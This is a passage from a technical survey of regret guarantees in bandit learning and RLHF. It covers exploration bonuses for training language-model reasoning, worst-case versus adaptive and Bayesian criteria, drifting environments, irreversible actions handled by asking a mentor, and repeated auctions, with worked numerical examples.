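where N is the number of candidate reward functions and D is their eluder dimension, which measures how often new data can still surprise a learner that has fitted all the old data. There is no coverage condition. A version for Markov decision processes has an extra factor of H², with T counting episodes.

Without a penalty, a small error in the estimated rewards can make the learner choose the wrong response every time. With the penalty, it only shifts the probabilities slightly. If f is the learner's estimate of the true reward r, its penalised regret in one round is approximately

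Var(f − r)/(2β),

where the variance is over the responses it samples. Regret therefore depends on the square of the error. If errors shrink as 1/√t, regret shrinks as 1/t, and the sum over T rounds is logarithmic.

For example, suppose two responses have rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, and β = 0.1. The best penalised policy picks the better response 73% of the time. A learner that estimates equal rewards picks it 50% of the time and has a penalised regret of 0.012 per round. If the learner estimates the reward difference as 0.05, half the true value, its regret falls to 0.003.

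This kind of regret differs from the one used in the rest of the theory. In the example, even the best penalised policy chooses the worse response 27% of the time, so it loses about 27,000 over a million rounds compared with always choosing the better one. The logarithmic bound therefore does not contradict the √T lower bound for ordinary bandits.

If the best response has starting probability p, ordinary regret exceeds penalised regret by at most βT·ln(1/p). Keeping this term to order √T requires β to be about 1/√T, which makes the factor 1/β in Zhao and colleagues' bound about √T. The penalty therefore speeds up learning only if it is acceptable to earn somewhat less than the highest reward.

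Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that the learner can do without optimism as well. In their setting, the learner sees which of two responses a person prefers. One response comes from its current policy and the other from the starting policy. After each comparison, the learner fits a model of the preferences and adopts the best penalised policy for that model, with no bonus for uncertainty. Its regret is of order

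e^(1/β) · D · log(NT).

The bound covers preferences that no single reward function can explain, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Regret here measures how much the learner's policy loses to its strongest opponent, relative to an equilibrium policy. In simulations, greedy sampling performed about as well as more complicated methods.

The key step is that every policy the learner might adopt gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its starting probability. The learner can therefore always sample any response that the starting model can produce. The greedy algorithm for contextual bandits, by contrast, gives most actions zero probability, so it needs varied contexts.

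The drawback is the factor e^(1/β), which is also the upper limit on C. This factor is about 2.7 for β = 1, 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 5 × 10⁸ for β = 0.05. With a weak penalty (small β), greedy sampling may take extremely long to try a response that the starting model seldom gives, and the guarantee becomes useless. Both results also assume that the true rewards or preferences are among the learner's candidates and that prompts come from a fixed distribution.

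### Bonuses based on the final answer

Experiments suggest that ordinary training leaves room for better exploration. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics questions. They counted the training questions that GRPO had solved at least once, and those that the untrained model solved with the same number of samples. GRPO solved more at first but eventually solved fewer than the untrained model.

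The cause was a loss of diversity. As GRPO trains the model to concentrate on correct answers to the questions it can solve, the model also gives fewer different answers to the questions it has not solved. It learns nothing from the unsolved questions, so the change must carry over from the solved ones.

Song and colleagues reward rare final answers instead of rare texts, because even a large sample contained fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. Their first bonus, modeled on UCB, is 1/√N for an answer the model has already given N times to the same question. With this bonus, the models solved more training questions but did not consistently do better on test questions.

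The UCB bonus suits noisy rewards, where repeating an action improves the estimate of its mean reward. But a wrong answer to a mathematics question is always wrong, so repeating it provides no new information. Song and colleagues therefore subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus the first three times it appears and a penalty from the fifth time on. This version improved training and test results over GRPO.

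A second method penalises an answer for appearing several times in the same group of samples, regardless of earlier training. On questions the models had not solved, this method produced an average of 5.4 different answers per group of eight responses, compared with 4.8 under GRPO and 4.9 with the UCB-based method. Models trained with the repetition penalty solved fewer training questions than those trained with the UCB-based bonus, but had higher pass@k for large k at the end of training. These averages come from only two training runs per method.

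Song and colleagues also model their approach as a bandit problem with K lines of reasoning that lead to only m different answers. If learning about one line of reasoning carries over to others with the same answer, regret is of order √(mT log T). Without that assumption, regret can be of order min(T, K), even when m is small.

### Bonuses based on the model's representations

Counting answers works only if the answers are short and easy to compare. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty with the model's own internal activations. They average the activations of the last layer over a response and compress the result to a vector h of 512 numbers. The bonus is

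hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ,

where the sum is over the vectors of the responses chosen so far, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. This is the standard measure of uncertainty in linear bandits. If λ is 1 and h has length 1, the bonus is 1 for a vector at right angles to all earlier ones, 1/2 after one identical response and 1/11 after ten.

The first experiment tested the bonus without any training. The model generated a large pool of responses to each question, and the algorithm repeatedly checked the response with the highest bonus. Measured by the number of checks needed to find a correct answer, this improved on random selection by over 50% on four of the five sets of tasks for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. On the hardest number puzzles, the Phi-4 model needed a third as many checks as with random selection.

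The weakest models gained nothing from the bonus or got worse, probably because their activations contain less information about what a response means. The bonus also failed when the researchers made sampling much more random, since incoherent text looks novel too. Generating the pool takes as much computation as before, so the method reduces only the number of checks. This is worthwhile when a check needs an expert or a laboratory. In a test on protein sequences, the average number of checks fell from 240 to 7, but the checks were computer predictions, not laboratory results.

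During training, Tuyls and colleagues added the bonus to GRPO's reward, comparing each response with the others in its group. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well with 80 samples as the GRPO-trained model with 256. On the three test sets, it needed 3 to 13 times fewer samples to match GRPO's pass@256. At large k, the model trained with GRPO alone did worse than the untrained model, while the one trained with the bonus did as well or better.

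The untrained model also assigned lower probability to the new responses than to GRPO's. This suggests that training did more than amplify the solutions the model was already most likely to produce, but an improbable response can be an unusual wording of a familiar argument. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so its result is less certain than those on the larger test sets.

### Exploring within a response

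A model can also try several ideas within one long response. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, argue that models seldom do this because long responses are unlikely to begin with. If a model has at least a 0.1% chance of stopping at every token, its responses reach 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. Training can reinforce only what the model samples, so it may never reinforce longer reasoning, even though longer reasoning helps.

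Their method penalises a response for being shorter than a target length, but only if the answer is wrong. The target is set somewhat above the starting model's usual length for that question. A second penalty discourages the model from reaching the target by repeating itself. The method improved results by an average of 4.4% on tasks like those used in training and 2.7% on others. Wang and colleagues measure exploration by the number of different short token sequences in a response. New wording alone can raise that number, and when they rewarded it directly, the models learned to exploit it.

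The best strategy may depend on the starting model. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis et al., 2026) distinguishes breadth, sampling many independent solutions, from depth, refining a few promising ones. Suppose the best approach to a problem makes up 30% of a model's attempts and succeeds 40% of the time, while attempts overall succeed 15% of the time. According to the paper's formulas, a model with 16 attempts must spend at least 40% of them on breadth to have a 90% chance of finding that approach. Refinement then beats independent sampling if breadth takes up at most 68% of the attempts. If the best approach makes up only 5% of attempts, a 90% chance of finding it requires 45 attempts, more than the 16 available, so none are left for refinement.

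They tested this on eight versions of three models, using 1,024 of the hardest problems in a mathematics dataset. Each model had the same total budget for independent sampling and for two kinds of refinement. One kind branched off where the model was least certain of the next token, and the other had the model criticise its failed attempt and try again. Refinement mostly helped or made no difference for models that had already had instruction or reinforcement training, whose responses are less diverse. For models without that training, it made little difference or reduced the success rate.

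The formulas assume that the learner can recognise the best approach once it has sampled it, which real models cannot do reliably. The trained and untrained versions also differ in more than diversity; for example, an untrained model may be bad at criticising its own work. Choraria and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset, prompts, model size and sampling settings could also affect the comparison.

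## How to choose a guarantee

Anyone who deploys a learner has to choose its guarantee before seeing any data. There is an argument for protecting against the worst case and another for using algorithms that adapt to easy environments, but the premises of both can be challenged.

### The argument for insurance

The case for a worst-case guarantee has three premises:

- A learner cannot verify that its environment is benign, for example that its losses are independent draws from fixed distributions.
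- If it assumes this and is wrong, its regret can grow linearly.
- A worst-case guarantee limits regret to order √(KT) in every environment.

It follows that the learner should accept some extra exploration as the price of insurance.

One objection is that a learner can test for random losses while it runs. *Betting on Moments* (2026) develops tests of exchangeability, the property that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution always have this property. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against exchangeability, at odds that are fair if it holds. If it does hold, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units, so a test that rejects exchangeability at that point seldom does so falsely, however long it runs.

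The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, because the gambler may be betting on the wrong kind of departure. Bandit data also break exchangeability even when the environment is perfectly random, because an improving learner records lower losses over time. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) avoids this problem by testing whether outcomes for a given context and action keep the same distribution. It compares the record with reshuffled versions of itself.

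A learner cannot detect a change in an arm it does not play, so SAPO, the algorithm in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, keeps testing the arms it has rejected. Each test is weak, with constant rates of false alarms and missed changes, so SAPO repeats it several times before it stops treating an arm as random. This testing is a form of exploration that limits regret when the rewards are not random, but it cannot establish that they are random.

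Regret can grow linearly when the assumption fails, as it did for UCB1 and Thompson sampling in the experiment with changing means. Milder failures may do little harm.

Nor is √(KT) always a small price, since with tiny gaps it can exceed the regret from never playing the best arm.

### The argument for adapting

The opposing argument is that real problems seldom resemble the environment that attains the worst-case bound, and that guarding against that environment requires extra exploration in every easier one. On this view, a learner should use an algorithm whose regret is lower when the problem is easy.

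The hard environment contains ordinary random losses and arms that are nearly tied. An organisation that has already discarded its bad options may have only nearly tied ones left. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the hardest gap between arms is on the order of 0.03, which is a plausible difference between two competent designs. Greedy methods did well in the contextual bandit bake-off, which supports the claim that many problems are easy, but the datasets may have suited those methods.

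In the ordinary bandit, Tsallis-INF provides both a worst-case and a data-dependent guarantee on pseudo-regret, though with a larger constant, so there is no need to give up one guarantee to get the other. A choice is necessary where no algorithm can provide both, as with unknown causal structure or high-probability regret against an adversary.

Adapting also does not help with planning, because an adaptive algorithm's bound depends on gaps or losses that nobody has measured yet. The algorithm may have low regret, but the user does not know this beforehand. A worst-case bound gives a figure in advance, but that figure is often useless.

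### Averaging over a prior

Bayesian regret avoids both the single hardest environment and the unknown actual one by averaging over a prior distribution. If the prior gives environment ν probability p(ν), then

Bayesian regret = Σ_ν p(ν)R(ν).

Given a prior, finding the best learner is a well-defined optimisation problem, but *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013) describes it as computationally hopeless in general unless the prior treats the arms as independent. Thompson sampling is a practical substitute. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved that its Bayesian regret is at most 5√(KT log T) for any prior, provided it uses the correct one. For independent arms, *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (2026) proves that the algorithm picks a suboptimal arm at most twice as often, on average, as any other policy, and the factor of two is the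 best possible.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) gives conditions under which the minimax regret equals the lowest achievable Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior. Under those conditions, a bound on Bayesian regret that holds for every prior is also a bound on minimax regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, use this relationship to prove that the minimax regret of an adversarial bandit is at most √(2KT), or about 4,470 in the running example. Their proof shows that a learner with this regret exists but does not construct one.

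Numerical work in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests that the least favourable prior for binary outcomes treats all arms alike and appears to make them as hard as possible to tell apart, much like the coin flips in the √(KT) lower bound.

The Bayesian criterion's weakness is that it depends on the prior. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) studies two arms and two candidate environments. If the prior gives the true environment probability p, the worst-case regret of Thompson sampling is of order √(T/p) for small p and √((1 − p)T) for p close to 1. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is 10,000 for p = 0.01 and 100 for p = 0.99. In the hard example for small p, only arm 1 has a different reward distribution in the two environments, so only playing arm 1 can correct the prior. But Thompson sampling seldom plays it, because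 the prior makes it look bad.

The problem can be worse if the prior excludes the true model, because regret can then persist however much data arrives. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies what Thompson sampling does with two arms and two wrong models. In one case, playing either arm produces evidence for the model in which that arm is better, so the learner settles on one of the arms by chance. In another, playing either arm produces evidence against the model in which that arm is better, so the learner keeps switching forever.

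| Criterion | What the user has to know | Consequence of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | The range of the losses and how they may depend on the learner | The bound may not hold |
| Data-dependent regret | The same, plus a rough value of the relevant quantity to predict the regret | Regret is higher than predicted, or linear if the algorithm relied on random losses |
| Bayesian regret | A prior over environments | Regret can be high in environments that the prior considers unlikely |

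### Questions about the application

The answers to six questions narrow the choice.

| Question | What follows from the answer |
|---|---|
| Can losses react to the learner? | If so, ordinary regret measures the wrong thing |
| Do they drift? | If so, the learner must keep checking rejected arms, and a fixed arm may be a poor benchmark |
| Is the horizon long enough for the likely gaps? | If not, gap-based formulas give no useful figure |
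| Does the mean or the tail matter? | If one very bad run would be unacceptable, explore more than logarithmic regret allows |
| Will anyone reuse the logs? | If so, give every action some minimum probability |
| Is a two-sided algorithm available? | If so, use it unless its constants are too large at this horizon |

The question about the horizon has a simple numerical check. With K − 1 bad arms, a common gap Δ and outcome variance σ², the Lai–Robbins formula is about 2(K − 1)σ² ln T/Δ. This is below ΔT, the regret from never playing the best arm, only if

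T/ln T > 2(K − 1)σ²/Δ².

### Drifting environments

When the best arm changes, the learner can be compared with the best arm in each round, which is a stricter benchmark. Dynamic regret is the learner's total expected loss minus the sum of each round's lowest mean loss. No learner can guarantee sublinear dynamic regret if the means may change arbitrarily, so every sublinear bound assumes some limit on the change.

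Suk (2024), in *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, assumes that the gaps change smoothly. Rescale time so that the whole run has length 1, and suppose no gap changes faster than at rate λ. The minimax dynamic regret is then of order

√(KT) + (λK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

For ten arms, a million rounds and λ = 1, the second term is about 21,500, nearly seven times the first. Smoother changes bring the rate closer to √T.

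The META algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors without knowing how smooth the changes are. It drops an arm that appears to have lost more than about √(Kn), relative to the best arm in each round, over some stretch of n rounds. At random times, it brings all the arms back for a while to check whether a rejected one has improved. When no arms are left, it restarts. In the example, the logarithmic factor in its bound is about 440, which pushes the bound above T.

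Under drift, faster gap-dependent rates can't be achieved in general, but Suk proves that they can if some arm stays "safe", meaning that its dynamic regret stays below √(Kn) over every stretch of n rounds. The safe arm need not be the best in any round.

*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for abrupt changes that combines any stationary algorithm with a change detector and forced exploration. The learner regularly plays each of a small set of actions, and the detector checks each action's record for a point where the mean seems to shift. When it finds one, the stationary algorithm restarts from scratch. In experiments on nine kinds of bandit problem, the method consistently beat the alternatives.

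The guarantee covers only changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart. Suppose a site uses 5% of its visits for forced exploration of ten headlines, so each gets one forced showing per 200 visitors. Detecting a rise in click rate from 10% to 12% takes on the order of σ² log T/0.02² showings, or about 3,100 for T = 1 million visitors. At one showing per 200 visitors, that requires about 620,000 visitors. In the experiments, choosing which actions to check based on past results shortened the delay.

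MASTER, an earlier general method, checks for regret above the level that a stationary bound allows. According to Gerogiannis and colleagues, its thresholds are too high to detect changes at practical horizons. *DARLING* (2026) also identifies an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound and describes an easy repair as doubtful.

### A news recommender

Suppose a site shows ten articles to 100,000 visitors in a day. Nine have a click rate of 4% and the best has 4.5%, so never showing the best article would lose 500 clicks. The worst-case scale √(KT) is 1,000 and the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 1,600. Both exceed 500, so neither is informative. A first-order bound in terms of the best article's 4,500 clicks scales as √(10 × 4,500), or about 210. The site should therefore prefer an algorithm that exploits the low click rate, though the constants in its bound could cancel the advantage.

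Using information about the visitor may matter more than any of these bounds. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, tested a contextual bandit on over 33 million events from Yahoo's front page. It received 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context. A similar gain here would add at least 500 clicks a day, as much as the whole difference between the best article and the others.

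When a site chooses which articles to show, one visitor's clicks hardly depend on what earlier visitors saw, so ordinary regret is a reasonable measure. But the available articles change, and so does interest in them, so the algorithm should not assume that click rates stay fixed for long.

The site will probably also want to test new algorithms on old data. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes how to do this with logs of articles shown uniformly at random. The method steps through the log and keeps only the events where the new algorithm would have chosen the article actually shown. With K articles, this keeps one event in K on average. If the events are independent draws from one distribution, the kept events have the same distribution as if the new algorithm had run live.

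Simulating one day at this site takes about a million random events. If the site shows random articles to 10% of its visitors, it collects a million events in 100 days and loses about 45 clicks a day, around 1% of the total. That is a modest loss if the site expects to use the data to compare many algorithms, but regret against the best article doesn't measure the value of the data.

### A dosing trial

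Suppose a trial compares three doses in 300 patients. About half the patients recover, and the best dose has a recovery rate ten percentage points above the others. Never using the best dose would mean 30 fewer recoveries than always using it. Lattimore and Szepesvári's worst-case bound, √(2KT), is 42, and the Lai–Robbins formula gives 57. Both figures exceed 30, so neither provides a useful guarantee for a trial this short.

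Bayesian regret is a more natural criterion here, because earlier studies can supply a prior and the designers can simulate the whole trial. But theory offers little protection if the prior is slightly wrong. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) bounds the cost to Thompson sampling by

2T² · TV · B,

where B is the largest possible difference between two arms' means. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and assumed priors give to any event. Regret is at most BT in any case, so the bound is informative only when TV is below 1/(2T), or 0.17% for 300 patients. The designers therefore need to simulate the trial under pessimistic priors too.

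Average regret is only part of the goal. Future patients depend on the dose that the trial finally recommends, so the designers should check how often the trial would recommend the wrong one. They should also look at the worst simulated runs, because average regret can be low even when some runs settle early on a poor dose and keep giving it to patients.

### Irreversible actions

If a dose can cause permanent harm, neither kind of regret bound is enough. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", which amounts to an irreversible choice between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other to a reward of 0.

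A second environment swaps the good and bad doors. A learner that opens the left door with probability p has regret of about (1 − p)T if that door is good and pT if it is bad. The larger of these is at least T/2, so every learner has linear regret in at least one of the two environments.

Data-dependent bounds do not help, even though the rewards behind each door have no noise and never change, and the gap between the doors is as large as possible. The problem is hard because the learner gets only one try. Episodic bounds for reinforcement learning avoid this difficulty because the process restarts after every episode.

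Plaut and colleagues group the ways out by what they assume:

- Every mistake is recoverable, because the process restarts or the learner can always get back. Some definitions of regret have a similar effect by comparing the learner with the best behaviour from wherever it has ended up. A learner behind the bad door then counts as successful.
- The learner already knows which actions are dangerous, or knows a safe policy.
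- The learner can ask a mentor what to do.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, a learner that can ask a mentor for help must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They find an exception when the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense.

The 2025 algorithm also assumes that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Before taking an action, it measures the distance from the current state to the nearest state in which the mentor recommended that action. If the distance is above a threshold, it queries the mentor; otherwise, it usually acts alone. Both its regret relative to the mentor's performance and its number of queries grow more slowly than T.

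If n numbers describe each state, the learner asks its mentor on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions over T rounds. Ignoring constants, a million rounds require about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10. Safe learning is therefore possible in principle, but a learner in a complicated setting would depend on its mentor for a very long time.

### Repeated bidding

In repeated auctions, the losses may depend on the learner's behavior. Bidders compete for one item per round under rules set by an auctioneer who may know everyone's learning algorithm. Mark Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that such an auctioneer can take the full value of the item from a bidder who uses Hedge or many other standard low-regret algorithms. For example, the auctioneer can make high bids profitable for a while and then raise the price. A learner that relies on total past results keeps bidding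 high long after high bids have stopped being profitable.

The bidder's regret stays low throughout, because regret takes the auctioneer's rules as given. A tighter regret bound would therefore not protect the bidder.

Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, gives a remedy that works with any low-regret algorithm. A strategy in which higher values lead to higher bids divides the range of possible values into intervals, one for each bid. The algorithm learns how much probability to put in each interval, using the gradient of the bidder's expected profit. If there are n bidders, K possible bids and all bidders learn in this way, the auctioneer's total revenue is at most

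T × (revenue of the best fixed auction) + a term of order n√(T log K).

The best fixed auction here means the best one in which bidders gain by bidding honestly and never expect a loss. With five bidders, 100 possible bids and a million rounds, the extra term is about 10,700, or 0.01 per round when values lie between 0 and 1. Each bidder's regret is still of order √(T log K).

The result requires every bidder to learn this way and to see all the bids and rules after each round. It also requires that a higher bid never lower the chance of winning and that a bid of zero cost nothing. It limits only the auctioneer's revenue and does not prevent every kind of manipulation by rivals.

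### Policy regret

Unlike ordinary regret, policy regret counts how others would have reacted. To state both as formulas, let ℓ_t(a₁, …, a_t) be a loss that may depend on all the learner's actions so far. Then

ordinary regret = E[Σ_t ℓ_t(a₁, …, a_t)] − min_a E[Σ_t ℓ_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, a)]

policy regret = E[Σ_t ℓ_t(a₁, …, a_t)] − min_a E[Σ_t ℓ_t(a, …, a)].

Only policy regret replaces the whole history. The two are equal when the losses depend only on the current action.

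Arora and colleagues give an example in which Exp3 does badly. After each round, an opponent uses the actions played so far to calculate Exp3's probabilities, then sets each arm's next loss equal to that arm's probability. Exp3's probabilities converge to equal values, so with ten arms it loses about 0.1 per round, or 100,000 over a million rounds. If the learner had played one arm throughout, the opponent would have calculated an ever smaller probability for that arm, and the learner's losses would have shrunk toward zero.

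The T^(2/3) rate against opponents with limited memory comes from repeating each action in blocks of τ rounds. If the opponent remembers the last m actions, only the first m rounds of a block depend on earlier blocks. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

For ten arms, a million rounds, m = 1 and R(J) = √(KJ), the best block length is about 74. The bound is then about 41,000, compared with 3,160 for ordinary regret.

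*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that low policy regret and low ordinary regret can be incompatible. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, either player gains by defecting in each round, but both do better if both cooperate. In the version used in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026), two players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 per round on average. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, they earn 0.6. Tit-for-tat still has linear ordinary regret, because defecting would have earned more in every round if the other player had kept cooperating.

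Liu and colleagues extend policy regret so that the alternative strategy may also respond to the history of play. Two players who use tit-for-tat have sublinear regret by this measure. Guaranteeing sublinear regret in general requires limits on how much the alternative strategy changes and how long the players' memories last.

### Classes with no worst-case bound

A class of environments can be so broad that no useful worst-case bound exists, even though a learner can do well in each environment separately. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (Hira, Boone and colleagues, 2026) studies arms with hidden states that change over time. For example, an arm may show its long-run value only after n plays in a row, with no upper limit on n. Regret here is the reward lost relative to playing the best single arm throughout.

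For every learner and every horizon T, some environment in this class causes regret of at least 11T/4800. This bound is only about 2,300 over a million rounds, but it grows linearly with T. At any horizon, some environments have arms whose value takes too long to learn.

In a fixed environment, an algorithm called UCB-NOM has regret of order

Σ f(T)² log T/Δ + Σ Δ · β²,

summed over the suboptimal arms. Here f is any function that grows without limit, and the user may choose one that grows as slowly as desired, which brings the regret close to logarithmic. The burn-in β is the time until f exceeds D, which measures how much an arm's starting state can affect its total reward. With f(t) = ln t, β is about 22,000 rounds for D = 10 and 485 million for D = 20. A slower function improves the first term and lengthens the burn-in.

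The two results are consistent because the linear bound applies to an environment chosen after the horizon is fixed, while the near-logarithmic bound applies to a fixed environment as the horizon grows. A user who does not know D therefore cannot tell when the near-logarithmic rate will begin.

Knowing an upper limit on D restores a worst-case bound of order D√(KT log T). For D = 10, ten arms and a million rounds, this expression is about 118,000, or 37 times √(KT).
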